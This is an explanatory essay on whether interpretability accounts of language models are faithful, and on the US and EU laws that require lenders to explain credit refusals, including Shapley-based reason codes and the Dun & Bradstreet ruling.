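The best argument for calling these accounts faithful is that researchers test them by intervening in the model. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and its graph includes a step for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before seeing the results of such tests, so they could not adjust the labels to fit. Gao and colleagues disabled everything outside their circuits in one test and only the circuits in another, much like the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for words. According to Neuronpedia, other groups, including researchers at Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have reproduced and extended the tracing work.

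The case against is stronger for attribution graphs than for sparse networks, because a graph describes an imitation of the model. The error nodes make the two match on one prompt, but the imitation could still reach the same output in a different way. The penalty on features may encourage this. A feature in the imitation can affect every later layer directly, so representing three steps as one may reduce the penalty. Some of the interventions are also weaker tests than they appear, because the procedure guarantees certain effects inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output. They also describe their published diagrams as subjective simplifications.

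Researchers therefore have to judge an account's faithfulness claim by claim. The claim that Claude looks up the last digit from the 6 and the 9 is well supported, because swapping the lookup feature changed the last digit of a year as expected. The claim that Claude never carries the 1 is weaker, because establishing it would require knowing that nothing relevant happened in the error nodes or the attention layers. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of a real calculation in the cosine problem but could not rule one out.

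An accurate reading of the internals may also have little practical use. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One of the newer tools explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped uncover unusual behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The cause stands out in such cases because it appears nowhere in the prompt. Karvonen's group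 did not test attribution graphs, which trace effects from one feature to the next and might do better.

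## Explanations required by law: credit refusals and automated decisions

The law already requires lenders to explain their decisions, although researchers have not settled these questions. The United States has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s, and European law gives people a right to information about automated decisions. Under both systems, an accurate explanation can still be legally inadequate.

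### The duty to state principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in American lending. Since Congress amended it in 1976, a lender that refuses an application has had to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender's statement of reasons to give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal.

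The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of the regulation, gives the details in an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not omit a principal reason, even one whose relevance will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

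Regulation B treats a letter that told our applicant only that their score was too low as insufficient, even though it would be accurate. Ticking the nearest reason on a standard form would be clear, but it is also insufficient if the lender did not use that factor. The bank's letter about "too many accounts open" would therefore break the rules if the number of accounts had not affected the decision.

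The law avoids much of the conflict between accuracy and clarity because it requires so little. A notice must correctly identify the factors that mattered most to one decision, but it need not describe the model. Rao's argument that regulators may demand the impossible concerns short copies of whole models, which this law does not require.

A credit refusal notice has two purposes, which a federal appeals court described in 1983 as consumer protection and education. Lenders who must explain their refusals should be less willing to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake in their file. Merely naming a factor may discourage discrimination, but it can fail to educate the applicant. Someone who reads "number of accounts" may not know whether they have too many or too few. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even a feature's share of the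 score can be insufficient to answer this question.

### The American rules at the end of 2026

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that using an algorithm too complex for them to identify those reasons was no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate them, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. This was close to Rudin's position, since a lender that could not validate its explanations could not lawfully use the model. A second document, from 2023, dealt with lenders that used AI and relied on the standard checklist of reasons.

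The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it now wants only guidance that is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It also planned to reduce its enforcement to what statutes require, and said the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

The duty did not change, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The official interpretation also remains in force, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. But there is no longer an official statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations, and the CFPB is probably less likely to check whether they do.

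In April 2026, the CFPB (2026) amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The agency's summary page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notices of refusal among the subjects the regulation covers. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the amendment took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms are challenging it in court, where written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

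The amendment does not change the notices, but it still matters for explanations. The effects test gave lenders a legal reason to compare outcomes between groups, and such comparisons would have exposed the disguised models that Slack and colleagues built. Without the test, regulators looking for discrimination may depend more on the reasons lenders state, which would make the accuracy of those reasons more important.

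### How Wells Fargo researchers proposed to choose the reasons

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods work only if each factor has its own score, as in Chen and colleagues' points tables. A neural network has no separate score for income if the effect of income depends on the applicant's debts.

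Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for models of this kind. They worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The bank groups closely related features into reasons that an applicant could understand. For example, three measures of overdue debt might become "late payments".
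2. It chooses a reference profile, which is a set of values that the model would approve.
3. It starts from the reference and switches the groups to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. Each group's average change over all possible orders is its Shapley value.
4. It names the groups with the largest values.

In symbols, the procedure divides the difference in scores into one contribution Eₖ for each group k:

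f(applicant) − f(reference) = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₖ

The score f is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Nair and colleagues prefer it because credit models usually have a simpler form on this scale.

With five groups, the bank needs to run its model on only 32 profiles and doesn't need a surrogate. Grouping also avoids some unrealistic profiles. If the bank switched every feature separately, one profile might combine the applicant's four overdue accounts with the reference's overdue total of zero, and the model's output for that profile would mean little.

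To demonstrate the procedure, Nair's group simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten features each and trained a network to predict default. They set it to refuse anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. Their reference profile had a risk of 1.6%, and one refused applicant had a risk of 85.8%.

| Reason | Share of the difference, features separate | Share, features grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (three features) | 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% | 75.7% |
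| Age of credit history | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Balances (two features) | 0.5% and −3.4% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit (two features) | 0.0% and −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Credit inquiries (two features) | 0% and 0% | 0% |

Without grouping, a notice with two reasons would have listed late payments twice and left out the age of the credit history. Grouping fixes this, but it also raises the share for credit history from 26.5% to 30.2%, although the model, the applicant and the reference are the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains that a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values.

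Grouping also makes the reason less specific. The same paper notes that a large share for revolving credit could come from high use of the available credit, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant might respond differently to each.

Nair and colleagues also think some models are unsuitable for giving reasons. They want predicted risk never to fall as missed payments rise, and to change smoothly as a continuous feature changes. They reject models that sort continuous features into bands, because nearly identical applicants can fall into different bands. This would rule out Chen and colleagues' points tables, which are among the easiest credit models to read. The objection seems too strong, since any approval threshold also separates nearly identical applicants, even when the model is smooth.

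### How the reference profile changes the reasons

Suppose a bank uses a model that scores risk in points, and refuses anyone who scores more than 10. The model gives one point for each year an applicant's credit history falls short of ten years, one for each 10% of their card limits they use, and one for each recent credit inquiry. It adds 4 points if the history is shorter than three years and card use is above 50%. The bank refuses an applicant who scores 23, and could compare this applicant with either of two approved borrowers.

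| | Refused applicant | Established borrower | New borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Card limits used | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Points | 23 | 2 | 10 |

The difference from the established borrower is 21 points. If the bank switches the history first, the score rises by 8, and switching card use then adds 9, including the 4 extra points. If it switches card use first, the score rises by 5, and switching the history then adds 12. The averages are 10 points for history and 7 for card use. Switching the inquiries adds 4 points in any order.

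The difference from the new borrower is only 13 points. Both people have two-year histories, so length of history gets no points. Card use now gets 9 points, because all 4 extra points appear when it changes.

| Reason | Compared with the established borrower | Compared with the new borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | **10** | 0 |
| Card limits used | **7** | **9** |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | **4** |

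A notice with two reasons would name credit history and card use in the first case, and card use and inquiries in the second. Each notice is accurate for its own comparison, but the two would lead the applicant to act differently. An applicant who followed the first might wait eight years for a longer history. One who followed the second could reduce their card use to 20%, stop applying for credit until the inquiries were no longer recent, and qualify with 10 points.

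The bank could average over several borrowers instead of choosing one, a method that *Conditional Weight of Evidence* sets out. An equal mix of these two gives 5 points to history, 8 to card use and 4 to inquiries, so the notice would name card use and history. But the bank would then have to choose the weights. Here it could name all three factors, since the CFPB objects only to naming more than four, but that would not work for a model with a dozen groups.

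This freedom could also help a dishonest lender. A factor gets no share when the applicant and the reference have the same value for it. A lender could therefore keep an embarrassing factor off the notice by choosing a reference that matches the applicant on it, and the shares would still add up.

### Which choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues examined which choices in the Wells Fargo procedure the law justifies, and concluded that the reference should be close to the line between approval and refusal. The notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where they fell short. The first of the CFPB's two methods also uses people who only just passed. By this argument, our bank should use the new borrower, who has exactly 10 points. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, but its published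 demonstration used a reference with a 1.6% risk when the cut-off was 25%.

The argument is good, but it shows what suits the law's purposes more than what the law requires. The CFPB's second method compares an applicant with the average of all applicants, which may not be close to the approval cutoff. Two banks using the same model but different methods could therefore give the same person different reasons for a refusal, and both could be complying with the law.

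Shanklin's group found no clear legal answer on how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments and inquiries independently raise them by 3 and 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect evenly, giving each factor 2, so a notice limited to two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But if the card use on file were wrong, correcting it alone would remove the whole 4, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

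Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would count neither factor as a reason for it. The law requires lenders to state the principal reasons but does not define "principal" precisely enough to choose between these rankings.

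### Europe and the phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is less specific about what an explanation should contain. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation mentions such a right only in a non-binding introductory recital.

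The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 15 in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, an Austrian phone company refused a customer known as CK because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information, but the ruling did not settle what the company had to disclose. A court in Vienna thought CK should receive at least the data used, the formula behind the score and the values assigned to CK, and asked the CJEU for guidance.

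In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU ruled that people can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* on the legal blog datenschutz notizen. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself.

So the Court's ruling, like Regulation B, rules out a kind of explanation that could be completely accurate. A bank could not comply by printing the 500 numbers in its neural network. A short formula might be different, since our bank's points system takes only four lines and most applicants could probably follow it if the bank showed them their own figures.

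The applicant should be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The company can help by telling them how far a change in the data would have changed the result. Our bank could write that it would have approved the applicant if they had used 20% of their card limits and had no recent inquiries. Wachter and colleagues recommended this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, with the GDPR in mind. The bank's explanation leaves out credit history, which accounted for at least 8 of the 23 points, so the bank would need to list the data it used as well. Many readers would also read too much into the explanation, as Xuan's group found.

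Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that they must then submit the information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. This could do more than the letter to make explanations faithful, because an applicant cannot tell whether a clear explanation is true. An authority with access to the model could check by lowering the card use in the application and running the model again to see whether the decision changes.

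### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's association.

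| | US credit law | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit | Automated decisions with significant effects | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including ones a person makes |
| What people can learn | The principal reasons | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
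| Standard of accuracy | Factors actually considered or scored | Procedure actually applied | Not stated separately |
| Standard of clarity | Specific; more than four reasons unlikely to help | Concise and intelligible | Clear and meaningful |

Article 86 could matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing a model's score, because the GDPR provision mainly concerns decisions without human involvement. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will presumably continue to govern fully automated refusals. Under American law, if an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

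It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The law firm guide *Digital Omnibus AI* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) explains that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. But amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponed provisions are sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it already applies. However, it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

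### Who receives explanations in practice

These laws give applicants a right to explanations, but most explanations from XAI tools seem to go to other people. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people about how their organisations used such tools. They found that most of the tools in use served engineers debugging models, not the people the models affected. The interviews predate the spread of chatbots, which can write an explanation for anyone who asks.

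There is much less evidence from recipients. Krishna's group interviewed data scientists, Dhaini's group interviewed specialists in language processing, and the study of Dutch finance used interviews with banks and their supervisors. None of these researchers asked refused applicants what they had understood. Shanklin and colleagues mention that the research organisation FinRegLab tested commercial tools for writing refusal notices, but the tests assessed the reasons the tools selected, not whether an applicant can use those reasons.

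American and European authorities have both accepted a compromise in which an explanation can be short and make only limited claims about one decision, but those claims must be true. American lenders have sent such notices for decades, which is some evidence that the compromise is workable. It is not evidence that applicants understand the notices, because a lender complies by sending the correct reasons whether or not anyone can follow them.

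The CFPB's advice to give no more than four reasons is a sensible guess, but the official interpretation cites no experiment to support it. New concepts slowed Lage's readers far more than extra lines did, so a notice with two unfamiliar terms might be harder to read than one with five familiar ones. A limit on the number of reasons would not prevent this.

Court cases are also a poor sample of explanations. CK went to court because Dun & Bradstreet had supplied too little information, which was easy to notice. An applicant whose refusal letter gives a clear, plausible but false reason has no obvious cause to complain, so a lack of complaints could mean either that the letters are accurate or that applicants cannot spot the false ones.
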